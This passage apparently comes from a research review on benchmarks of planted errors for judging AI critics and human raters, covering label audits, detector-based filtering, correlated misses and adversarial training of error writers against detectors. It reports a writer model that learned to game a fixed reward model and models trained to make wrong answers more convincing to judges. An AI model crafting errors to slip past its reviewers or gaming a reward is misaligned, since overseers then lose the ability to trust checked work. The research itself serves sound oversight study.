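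The audit may exaggerate both the number of bad pairs and how concentrated they are among the hard pairs. The main text describes the 120 pairs as a random sample, but according to an appendix, the annotators worked through pairs already suspected of being noisy. They also looked first at pairs that nearly all models had missed and skimmed those where the models' answers matched the label. They would therefore tend to find bad pairs among the hard ones even if bad pairs were evenly spread.

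Dropping the hardest pairs also changed what the benchmark covers. It removed 23 of the 126 remaining pairs in which the assistant fails to ask for clarification, but none of those in which it invents an answer or refuses needlessly. In a planted-error set, the same cut would discard many of the subtle errors that the filter was meant to find. Yet the ranking of the 21 models was almost the same with or without the hardest pairs, so bad labels may distort a ranking less than they distort a miss rate.

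The filter that Phan and colleagues used for *Humanity's Last Exam* also favoured questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answered one of these correctly was marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions using subject experts and repeated attempts by several models. It accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

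A question could fail because of an ambiguity or a notation error, so the 73% figure is not the share of wrong answers. The earlier estimate of expert disagreement was only 15.4%. After the revision, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Some of this gain may be circular, because the experts could see the models' answers when they decided on repairs. The exam's makers have since released a refined version of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond.

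Without an audit, an experimenter can't tell how much of a filtered set's difficulty comes from bad labels. Annotators have low agreement on the items that AFLite keeps, so bad labels may account for some of the difficulty there too.

### Checking that a rewrite is wrong

A validity check needs information that the detector doesn't have. With only the detector's information, the checker can't distinguish a very subtle error from no error.

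For code, the experimenter can require that the original passes every test and the rewrite fails at least one. Some bugs get through when the tests are incomplete. Land and Bikel found a JavaScript function in RM-Bench that was supposed to return two numbers but returned only the second, and it had still passed the tests. If a rewrite with a bug passes every test, the experimenter only loses a usable error. A rewrite that fails a test for an irrelevant reason is worse, because the filter is then more likely to keep it.

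SPC, which trains an error writer against a critic, uses a comparable test for reasoning. It continues the solution from the altered step and checks whether the final answer goes wrong.

**Simulation.** A simulator extends testing to circuits and physical systems, but its conventions influence the label. Three of Mahmud's invalid modules failed only one or two of the 100 or 200 checks, so narrow failures are worth inspecting by hand. Some of these will be real bugs that appear only under rare conditions. Where feasible, a formal proof that the rewrite behaves exactly like the original would identify harmless changes more reliably.

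A writer trying to make a subtle error can easily end up making none. Most prose has no tests to run, but a second model that sees the original beside the rewrite can judge whether the change matters, which is much easier than the detector's task. In *RankJudge*, the checking model received the source documents and was told which mistake to expect and where. It rejected 379 of 1,200 pairs. It rejected an especially large share of the "disorganized" answers, in which the assistant was supposed to bury the main point. At one stage it rejected 130 of 174 such pairs, often because the supposedly muddled answer was quite clear.

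Telling the checker what to expect may also bias it towards agreeing. Land and Bikel noticed that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a label after reading arguments for that label, when the choice was a matter of taste. It may be safer to show the checker the two versions in random order, without saying which is the original, and ask whether both could be correct.

The checker should preferably come from a different developer than the writer. GPT-5.5 did both jobs in *RankJudge*, so it may have approved pairs because it made the same mistakes in checking as in writing. When Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assess reviewers' explanations, each rated explanations from models in its own family more generously.

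Expert review can settle some questions that tests and models cannot, but 689 questions in *HLE-Verified* remain uncertain. An experimenter auditing raters should drop such cases, because it would be unfair to count something against a rater who had ten minutes when specialists with plenty of time cannot agree that it is an error.

Running the automatic checks before the filter and the expert review afterwards saves time. In the worked example, experts would review 235 survivors instead of 1,000 rewrites, which at half an hour each would take about 118 hours instead of 500. If they removed 90% of the invalid rewrites and kept every real error, the invalid share would fall from 19% to about 2%. With the 95% detector, it would fall from 49% to about 9%, which is still higher than in the original pool.

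### When the original is wrong

The "correct" original can contain a natural error. Abram (2026) points out in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* that a reviewer of a paper with a planted error may find that error, miss it, object to something correct, or find a real error that nobody planted. Automatic scoring can't reliably distinguish the last two, so it may count a real error as a false alarm.

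*RTLReviewBench* contains a case of this. All 12 models rejected one of the 114 supposedly correct modules. The output table in its specification requires a 1 for one combination of inputs, but the module produces a 0. The testbench had passed the module anyway. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two of the supposedly correct modules, so this case accounts for half of its false alarms.

Selecting difficult pairs also raises the share of bad originals. Mahmud published a second, harder set, containing the 22 pairs in which at least six of the 12 models had misjudged one of the modules. The faulty pair is necessarily among them, so it makes up 4.5% of the harder set, compared with 0.9% of the full set.

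Some wrong originals come from older datasets. Land and Bikel traced one to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the solver must find how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the official answer is 150. If a model rewrote that solution to reach 240, the experimenter would label the corrected version as the error.

A natural error in the original can also interfere with filtering. If the detector flags the natural error but misses the planted one, a filter that checks only the verdict will wrongly discard the item. A filter that compares the complaint with the planted error will keep it, but a rater who finds the natural error and stops reading will be scored as having missed the planted one.

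The experimenter can reduce these problems by running several strong reviewers on the originals before any model alters them, and having an expert check complaints that recur. If the experimenter instead dropped every flagged original without checking the complaint, the only control items left would be ones those reviewers had approved, and the reviewers' false alarm rates would look close to zero. To estimate those rates fairly, the experimenter would need control items chosen without using the same reviewers' verdicts.

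## How measured difficulty depends on the detector chosen

Suppose an experimenter has planted 1,000 errors in short answers like the one about the coat. Half are arithmetic slips (type A) and half are misread requests (type B), such as stating the price when the user asked how much they would save. A critic model redoes every sum, so it catches 90% of the slips but only 30% of the misread requests. People working quickly catch 40% of the slips and 70% of the misread requests. Within each type, whether a person catches an error is independent of whether the critic does.

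The critic misses 50 slips and 350 misread requests. If the experimenter keeps only those 400 errors, people catch 66% of them, compared with 55% of the whole pool. The filter makes the set harder for the critic but easier for people, because it removes most of the slips, which people are bad at spotting. If the experimenter instead keeps the errors that one person missed, 300 slips and 150 misread requests remain, and other people catch 50% of them.

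| Errors in the set | Number | Caught by the critic on a fresh run | Caught by another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 60% | 55% |
| Missed by the critic | 400 | 38% | 66% |
| Missed by one person | 450 | 70% | 50% |
| Missed by the critic and one person | 135 | 43% | 63% |

In the whole pool, the critic does slightly better than a person. It looks far worse than a person on the errors it missed itself, and far better on the errors a person missed. Keeping only the errors that both missed doesn't help much, because people still catch a larger share of the 135 remaining errors than of the original pool. A stricter filter, which keeps only errors the critic missed three times in a row, makes things worse. People catch 70% of the roughly 172 errors it leaves, nearly all of which are misread requests.

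### The general rule

A filter makes a set harder for a reviewer only if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the detector. Let m be the reviewer's miss rate on the unfiltered pool, q the detector's miss rate, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The reviewer's miss rate on the errors that the detector missed is then:

m + ρ · √( m(1 − m) · (1 − q)/q )

Both miss a share of the pool equal to mq plus the covariance of their misses, ρ√(m(1 − m)q(1 − q)). Dividing this sum by q, the share that the filter keeps, gives the formula.

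In the example pool, the correlation between the critic's misses and a person's is −0.18, so filtering on the critic lowers people's miss rate. The correlation between two people's misses is 0.09, so filtering on one person raises the miss rate of others, but by only 5 percentage points. If the correlation were zero, filtering would shrink the set without changing the reviewer's miss rate. The formula also covers regression to the mean, where the reviewer is the detector itself on a fresh run and ρ is the correlation between its runs.

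A strong detector magnifies the effect of even a weak correlation. The factor (1 − q)/q is 1 for a detector that misses half of the errors and 19 for one that misses 5%. If a reviewer misses 45% of the pool and ρ is 0.1, filtering on the weaker detector raises the reviewer's miss rate to 50%, while filtering on the stronger one raises it to 67%. A correlation of −0.1 would lower it to 40% and 23% respectively. An experimenter using a stronger detector therefore needs to know more about how its misses relate to the reviewers' misses.

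### How far models' misses overlap

Two good detectors will agree on most errors simply because both catch most of them. If each catches 90%, independent detectors would both catch 81% and both miss 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. A measure called error consistency allows for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two detectors agreed on 91% of the errors, their error consistency would be 0.5. When two detectors have the same detection rate, error consistency equals the ρ in the filtering formula.

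Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended the measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities models assign to each answer. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capability increased. They tested models on ordinary multiple-choice questions, not planted errors. The distinction between wrong answers also matters less in an audit, where a detector either catches the error or misses it.

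*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines ordinary exam questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Because the result only includes questions that both models failed, it doesn't establish how often two models fail on the same questions, which is what matters for a filter.

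The most direct evidence for planted errors comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). The test contained 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh session of the same model caught 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64, including 35 that Claude also caught. Removing the errors Claude caught would have left 94, of which GPT-5.4 caught 29, so GPT-5.4's detection rate would have fallen from 43% on the full set to 31% on the filtered set. The two models missed the same errors more often than chance would predict.

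Two Claude reviews caught 64 errors, no more than GPT-5.4 caught alone, while one review by each model caught 85. Two reviews by the same model seem to miss more of the same errors than reviews by models from different developers. GPT-5.4 may also just be a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. The figures for Claude are less certain because its review records contain no raw output.

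Song's results also partly resemble the two-type pool. Claude did better than other developers' reviewers on code but worse on documents. Filtering with Claude would therefore tend to raise the share of document errors in the finished set, and an experimenter who reported one overall detection rate for that set might not notice.

A panel also catches errors that its best member misses. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of the planted errors using the passage-by-passage reviewing tool, and six models using the same tool together caught 83.3%. If GPT-5.5 had been the filter, the other five models together would have caught about 41% of the surviving errors. Some of those catches come from having five more attempts, because GPT-5.5 would probably have caught some of the same errors on a second run.

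### Do people and models miss the same things?

If human raters will take the finished test, the relevant correlation is between the critic's misses and the raters' misses. No available evidence on this correlation comes from planted errors filtered by a critic, and studies of other tasks have had mixed results.

*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, which are ordinary test items. Most models did better on puzzles that people found easier. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that all three human participants had solved and 17.8% of the 43 that all three had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43. A set of items selected because people failed them can therefore be hard for a weak model and fairly easy for a strong one.

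Marking answers is closer to a rater's job than solving puzzles is. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results from many studies in which language models marked short answers by schoolchildren. Models did not reliably do worse on the items that human markers often disagreed about. Some items that people marked consistently were hard for models, perhaps partly because of the children's spelling. The answers had no planted errors, and disagreement between markers is only a rough measure of how hard an item is.

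Several models can agree on how difficult something is and still misjudge how difficult people find it. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models estimated how difficult exam questions would be for students. The larger models' estimates converged, but they differed systematically from the students' actual results. Agreement among five critic models that an error is subtle is therefore weak evidence that people will overlook it.

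The sign of the correlation may also vary with the kind of error. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) includes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o frequently answered "torch". A pool with many such items would resemble the misread requests in the worked example, and a pool of long calculations would resemble the arithmetic slips. People and models might both do poorly on a pool of obscure technical errors.

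### Eighteen filters on the same questions

In 2021, Phang and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the filter. They took four datasets without planted errors, two for natural language inference and two for common-sense questions. They filtered the evaluation part of each with AFLite, using 18 models in turn to supply the embeddings. They then fine-tuned the same 18 models separately and measured every model on every filtered set. The models ranged from very small versions of BERT to DeBERTa, then one of the strongest of its kind.

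Stronger filters produced sets that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%.

Stronger filters also scrambled the models' ranking on MNLI and SNLI. On the two common-sense datasets, strong models generally stayed ahead of weak ones, but the exact order still varied. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filter may select questions that are unfair to particular models, or may leave questions so hard that every model is close to guessing and a few lucky answers decide the order. Because all the MNLI scores fell within about 10 percentage points of each other, luck probably explains much of the scrambling.

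Nearly all models built from the same pretrained model as the filter ranked several places lower on the filtered set than on the unfiltered one, and none ranked higher. Luck doesn't explain this pattern. The effect also appeared in Adversarial NLI, where people wrote the questions to fool a specific model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on these questions, while most other models scored close to chance.

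The weakest models showed something like the reversal in the worked pool. On three of the four datasets, their scores tended to rise slightly as the filter got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, so a weak filter keeps the questions on which those rules fail, while a strong filter answers them correctly and removes them. If so, strengthening the detector can make the filtered set easier for some reviewers.

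The choice of filter also affected how often annotators agreed on the labels of the questions that were kept. On MNLI, they agreed 88.5% of the time on the full set, 87.2% on the questions kept by the weakest filter and 73.2% on those kept by the strongest. They agreed 90.6% of the time on the questions that the strongest filter removed in its first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the remaining questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

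### A filter that a stronger model got past

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered questions with one model and then tested whether the result held for others. The questions were ordinary four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Ovcharov wanted to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone.

Many of the options are complete statements about law, so a model that knows the law can sometimes recognise the right one. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not legal language. People wrote these options, but that one resembles an error planted by changing a single word.

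Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options for each question in eight random orders, without the question text, and dropped any question it answered correctly five or more times. This left 8,128 of the 11,990 questions. Other models then tried to answer these from the options alone. An ideal filter would have reduced every model's accuracy to 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

| Model | Correct on kept questions | Correct on removed questions | Same choice as Haiku |
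|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 80.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 78.9% | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 73.0% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 66.5% | 47.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 23.9% | 60.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 33.7% | 18.2% |

The filter worked when judged by Haiku's results, but GPT-5.6 could still answer more than half of the kept questions without seeing them. Its results on kept and removed questions imply that it would have scored about 60% on the full bank, so filtering lowered its score but removed only around a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

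Llama 3.1 8B also scored above 25%, because it chose the first option 92% of the time and the first option was correct for 29% of the kept questions. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model would score from its position preference alone and subtracted this from its actual score. This left GPT-5.6 with an advantage of 26.5 percentage points and Sonnet 4.6 with one of 8.1. The other ten models that had taken no part in the filtering were within 1.5 points of zero.

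Five more models took the test in November 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage of 24.0 points, GPT-5.4 had 10.5, and the other three had 3.1 or less. The questions had been public since 2024, so the models might have seen them in training. Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each of several hundred questions and asked the models to reproduce it. They sometimes could, but they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone, so memory doesn't seem to explain the result.

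The last column of the table gives suggestive evidence for the general rule. Models that more often chose the same option as Haiku tended to have a larger gap between removed and kept questions, as one would expect if the filter hurts models that share its mistakes. The correlation was 0.89 across 12 models. But Llama 3.1 8B had both the lowest agreement and by far the smallest gap, because its choices barely depended on the content of the options. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.58 across only 11 models, so the evidence is much weaker than the first figure implies.

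The experiment used one question bank and one filter, and measured guessing from the answer options instead of the ability to find mistakes. It is most relevant to wording that gives away planted errors. Even if an experimenter filters rewrites until a small critic can't distinguish them from correct answers without seeing the question, a larger critic might still recognise them by the way they are written.

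### Filters that preserved the ranking

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had better results with a milder filter in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. For one part of the benchmark, they gave seven open-weight models 2,665 ordinary multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong.

They then checked whether the selected questions were hard only for the models that had selected them. In this leave-one-out test, they removed one model from the panel, selected the questions again using the other six, and tested the removed model on the new selection. The table also gives each model's score on the published set, which that model had helped to select.

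| Model | All questions | Selected without it | Selected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% |

Filtering made the questions harder for models that had taken no part in it. Huang and colleagues report that the models kept the same ranking, except that Nemotron and Gemma 3, which had been less than a point apart, swapped places. The score of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from outside the panel, fell from 72.0% to 59.0%, about as much as the others' scores.

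The difference between the last two columns is the penalty for helping to select the questions. A question was kept if any of seven models got it wrong, so adding a model to the panel adds only the questions that it alone got wrong. There were 17 of these for Mistral and 191 for Llama, which lowered their scores by 0.8 and 6.0 percentage points. The penalty is small because this rule gives no single model much influence on the set. Under a rule that required every model to fail, panel members would score zero on the filtering run and could be at a much greater disadvantage on a new run.

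*MMGist* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary questions about images. Its filtering cut 23,250 questions to 7,262 and lowered the average score of 27 models by 20.3 percentage points. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.98, and the top three models stayed the same.

Huang and colleagues could not preserve their benchmark's level of difficulty. They fixed the selection on 24 August 2026, and the reported panel members scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the published set, which was the target range. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish between how long a benchmark can separate models and how long its stated level of difficulty remains true.

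### Does a filter disadvantage its own family?

Phang and colleagues found a clear penalty for models built from the same base as the filter, but the evidence from newer models is less clear. In Ovcharov's experiment, Sonnet 4.6 chose the same option as Haiku 4.5, which comes from the same developer, less often than most other developers' models did. In *FLAWS*, the errors that GPT-5 had filtered were not clearly harder for GPT-5 than for other models.

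*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for family bias directly. Each item is a conversation in Japanese that tries to persuade a model to give unethical medical advice, rather than a planted error or an ordinary test question. The model gets a safety score from 1 to 10 for how well it resists. The researchers kept only harmful requests that at least two of five models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, had refused. Refusing was the correct response, so this filter kept items that models had handled well, and any family bias should favour the filtering families instead of penalising them.

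The researchers compared 15 models from those families with three general models from other developers. The outside models averaged 6.17. Claude models averaged 8.81 and GPT models 8.75, but Qwen models averaged 6.27, Gemini 5.66 and DeepSeek 5.62. If the filter had given its own families a large advantage, all five should have done better than the outside models. Liu and colleagues think Claude and GPT models scored higher because they are safer.

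The statistical tests can't rule out a bias. A rank test found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.30), but with only three outside models it could have missed a large one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average scores ran from 0.03 to 2.11 points, just excluding zero. After the filtering, other models rewrote the requests as longer conversations, which may have weakened any advantage.

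After allowing for each model's average score and each item's difficulty, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model than on those written by others. Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference. A model may therefore be good at writing material that other models in its family handle badly. In a planted-error set, this could make errors written by Claude harder for a Claude critic even before any filtering. A test that used the same family as writer and detector couldn't separate this effect from the effect of filtering.

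### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

*What Makes Something Hard(er)? (2026)* points out that a single model's errors reflect both an item's difficulty and that model's own weaknesses. The proportion of each seems to explain why some filters transferred better than others. When items are selected using several models' failures instead of one model's, the models' individual weaknesses partly cancel out, so the remaining items are more likely to be difficult in general.

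The reviewers' ranking stays the same if the filter raises all their miss rates by similar amounts, or raises them less for the better reviewers. In the leave-one-out test by Huang and colleagues, models lost between 8.5 and 15.1 percentage points, and the two strongest lost the least, so the gap between first and last place widened from 17.7 points to 22.5. In the worked pool, when errors are filtered on the critic, the critic loses 22 points on a fresh run and people gain 11. They began only 5 points apart, so their order reverses.

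How well the filtered questions separate models also depends on the filter's strength relative to the models being tested. Phang and colleagues' strongest filter was also the strongest model in the test. On the two natural language inference datasets, it left questions that no model could answer much better than chance, so small differences decided the ranking. On the two common-sense datasets, most models still scored far above chance, and the ranking held up better. In Ovcharov's experiment, most of the models scored close together near 25%, while GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored well above that. The filter had removed most of what separated the weaker models but left plenty for the stronger ones to find. Huang and colleagues' filter kept many questions that most of the panel could answer, so the remaining questions still separated models across a wide range.

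None of these filters produced a difficulty level that held for stronger models. GPT-5.6 did much better than Haiku on the questions Ovcharov kept, and newer models exceeded the range Huang and colleagues set. The two studies seem to disagree mainly because Ovcharov asked whether a low score would carry over to other models, while Huang and colleagues asked whether the ranking would.

Exam results for different models tend to rise and fall together, so a set of planted errors filtered by a varied panel may give a usable ranking of broadly similar critics, even though the detection rates soon go out of date. There is less reason to expect a usable ranking when the test compares critics with people, because the two may be good at finding quite different errors, as in the worked pool. Whether critics appear to outperform people could then depend on who filtered the errors.

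### Checking a set against other detectors

The simplest check is to run at least one held-out detector, preferably from another developer, on both the unfiltered errors and those that survive filtering. If its detection rate falls much less from the first set to the second than the reference detector's does on a fresh run, much of the difficulty is specific to the reference detector. Testing only the surviving errors isn't enough, because a held-out detector that catches 40% of them might have caught 30%, 40% or 60% of the errors before filtering.

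With a panel, the experimenter can also use the leave-one-out test. For each member in turn, the experimenter selects the errors using only the other members' verdicts, then counts how many of those errors the excluded member caught. This works only if every member reviews every rewrite, even after another member has caught the error, but it then requires no new runs.

Ovcharov recommends filtering with models from several developers and accepting a smaller set. Phang and colleagues suggest combining varied filters or giving items different weights, but note that this would cost more and would not remove the questions on which people disagree. If the models' blind spots overlap, the combined filters also provide fewer independent checks than there are models. Huang and colleagues published a difficulty record for every question, so that others can select a new set from the existing questions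 as models improve. The equivalent for planted errors is to publish the discarded rewrites with each detector's verdicts, versions and dates.

For human raters, the experimenter first needs to know whether the correlation with the critic is positive. A pilot could show a few hundred unfiltered errors to raters and to the critic, with one rater per error. With 200 errors, the standard error of the estimated correlation would be about 0.07, so the pilot could probably detect a correlation of −0.18, as in the worked pool, but not distinguish 0.05 from zero. If the critic misses only 5% of the errors, even a correlation of 0.05 would change the raters' apparent miss rate by about 11 percentage points.

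## Training the error writer and the detector against each other

In adversarial training, the error writer learns from the detector's misses, which it doesn't do with most filters. The writer gets a reward when the detector misses a planted error, the detector gets one when it catches the error, and both train on the results before the next round. Adversarial NLI and the CriticGPT paper also updated their detectors along the way, but people did the writing.

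Researchers mostly use this method to get a better detector. It also produces errors that got past a detector, which could serve as a test for other reviewers. Whether they make a good test depends on whether the writer has learned to make errors that are harder to notice in general, or only errors that its current detector misses.

### How SPC trains its two models

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of mathematical reasoning this way, using two copies of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy, the "sneaky generator", turns a correct solution step into a wrong one. The other, the critic, is given the problem and the solution so far and judges whether the latest step is correct.

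Both copies first learned their roles from examples. For the writer, Chen and colleagues took pairs of steps from PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions with human labels on each step. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same partial solution. GPT-4 chose one of five error types and described how to get from the correct step to the incorrect one, and the writer learned to imitate these descriptions. For the critic, a reasoning model wrote long critiques, GPT-4 shortened them, and the researchers kept about 21,800 whose verdicts matched the human labels.

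Each round of the game then goes as follows:

1. Several language models solve maths problems step by step.
2. The writer alters a randomly chosen step in a correct solution.
3. The model that wrote the solution finishes it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step succeed and none of those from the altered step do.
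4. The critic judges the confirmed errors, mixed with correct steps.
5. If the critic catches an error, it scores +1 and the writer −1. If it misses the error, the scores are reversed. The writer also scores −1 for any altered step that failed the check.
6. Reinforcement learning makes each model more likely to repeat its winning outputs.

Suppose the writer changes the last step of the cyclist's answer so that it averages the two speeds. Most continuations would report 22.5 km/h, but if even one corrected the result to 20 km/h, the program would drop the error. The check therefore removes harmless changes, but it also removes real errors that the solving model sometimes corrects, which in effect makes that model a second detector. A correct but confusing step could also pass the check if the solving model reached a wrong answer from it every time.

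The penalty for failing the check affected how often the writer's altered steps derailed the solving model. Before the game, 21.5% of them did. When Chen and colleagues trained a writer without the penalty, the share fell to 12.1%, presumably because nothing discouraged harmless changes. With the penalty, it rose to 33.6% after two rounds.

### What the critic gained

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three human-labeled sets of model-written solutions, so the errors were natural. Each test used equal numbers of correct and wrong steps.

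| Test | Before the game | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average score | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps caught | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| PRM800K, correct steps flagged | 32.2% | 40.6% | 25.2% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps flagged | 54.1% | 31.6% | 31.8% |

The critic's average score rose on all three sets, partly because it raised fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions from reasoning models, its detection rate fell by 11 percentage points, but its average still rose because its false alarm rate fell by 22 points. On PRM800K, its false alarm rate fell by more over both rounds than its detection rate rose.

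Most of the improvement on ProcessBench came in round 1, when the critic trained on errors from a writer that had not yet been trained against the critic. Errors it wrote after that training entered the critic's training data only in round 2, which added 0.9 points. On PRM800K, however, round 2 added more to the average than round 1 did.

### Keeping the opponents matched

The second round of training made the critic worse at first. The round 1 writer fooled the round 1 critic with only 13.2% of its confirmed errors. When Chen and colleagues trained the critic on data from that match and from round 1, its ProcessBench score dropped from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then pitted the same writer against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and trained the original critic on the data from both rounds, which produced a score of 77.7%. They suggest that a critic learns little from an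 opponent it nearly always beats, though they also mention overfitting as a possible cause of the drop.

A writer can also be too strong. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, had one model plant bugs in real software and another try to repair each bug four times. In 47 of 63 cases all four repairs failed, and in three cases all four succeeded. The repairer learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same bug, so it learned nothing from these 50 cases. Liang and colleagues therefore rewarded the writer only for bugs that the repairer could learn from, either because a stronger model could demonstrate the repair or because the repairer sometimes succeeded. The reward in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) also penalizes valid bugs that are too easy or too hard.

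This improves training, but such a reward leads the writer to produce errors that are moderately difficult for one particular model at a particular time, rather than the subtlest errors it can produce.

### The Hide and Seek Game

In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a single model, Qwen3-4B, acts as both error writer and detector, with a different prompt for each role. In the "Sneaky" role, it gets a maths problem and writes a complete wrong solution, instead of altering a correct one. In the "Diagnosis" role, it gets that solution along with the reference answer and reports what is wrong. A separate model, which is not trained, then uses the report to try to correct the solution.

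Each role has a main goal and a secondary one, which combine into a reward:

reward = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

Sneaky is rewarded mainly for a wrong final answer, and secondarily for making the diagnosis and the correction fail. Diagnosis has to judge correctly whether the solution is wrong, and earns more if its report leads to a successful correction. A wrong solution in the right format earns Sneaky a reward of at least about 0.6, and the rest depends on how well it hides the error.

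Training alternated between the roles across 600 steps. Sneaky wrote eight solutions to each problem, and Diagnosis wrote eight reports on the solution with the highest reward. At the end, Zou and colleagues kept the version of the model whose errors were hardest to correct.

They report that the game improved diagnosis by 16.8 to 31.4 percentage points over baselines such as GPT-4o, measured by successful corrections. Five models tried to correct Sneaky's solutions, first with their own diagnoses and then with those of the trained Diagnosis role. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.6% to 67.0%, and DeepSeek V3's from 53.2% to 70.0%.

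This is weak evidence that Diagnosis became a better detector. Diagnosis was given the reference answer, so it did not have to work out whether a solution was wrong, and its report could lead the correcting model to the right result. It had also trained against the same Sneaky role that wrote the test errors. The comparison included no natural errors, and no correct solutions from which to calculate a false alarm rate.

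Zou and colleagues released a set of Sneaky's errors with diagnoses. The reference answers show that the final results are wrong. But Sneaky writes each solution from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with, and anyone looking for the flaw has to rely on the diagnosis.

### Subtler errors, or errors that suit one opponent

Zou and colleagues trained two other error writers, one against a fixed reward model and one with no opponent. The same five models diagnosed and tried to correct errors from all three writers. They failed on 56.2% of the errors from the Hide and Seek Game, 38.5% of those from the writer with the fixed opponent, and 27.4% of those from the writer with none. Since DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o had taken no part in the training, the game seems to have produced errors that are harder in general. Part of the difference may come from the measure, though, because only the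 game's writer was rewarded for errors that resist correction.

The writer trained against the fixed opponent left an obvious mistake or a clear hint that something was wrong in 94.6% of its solutions. It had learned to exploit the reward model's tendency to give high scores to solutions that contained an admission of error. Such errors would fool hardly anyone else. Only 7.4% of the solutions from the Hide and Seek Game had an obvious flaw of this kind or a wrong final answer attached to correct reasoning.

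*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the transfer between detectors more directly. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B to give answers to school maths problems that it would itself judge correct. Zhou did not ask it for errors, but it had to answer with little reasoning, and its accuracy was only about 20% both before and after training. Zhou then showed the answers to other models, and the table gives the share of wrong answers that each accepted.

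| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the opponent) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |

The wrong answers became more convincing to every judge, but the Llama model's miss rate rose only about a third as much as the opponent's. Measuring the difficulty of these errors only with Qwen3-4B would overestimate it for Qwen3-14B and even more for Llama, but not for Gemma.

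Training against a panel had a broader effect. When Zhou rewarded only answers that Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted, the share of wrong answers that fooled the whole panel rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. This is a problem for anyone using the panel as a reward, but useful for someone who wants errors that are hard for more than one detector to catch.

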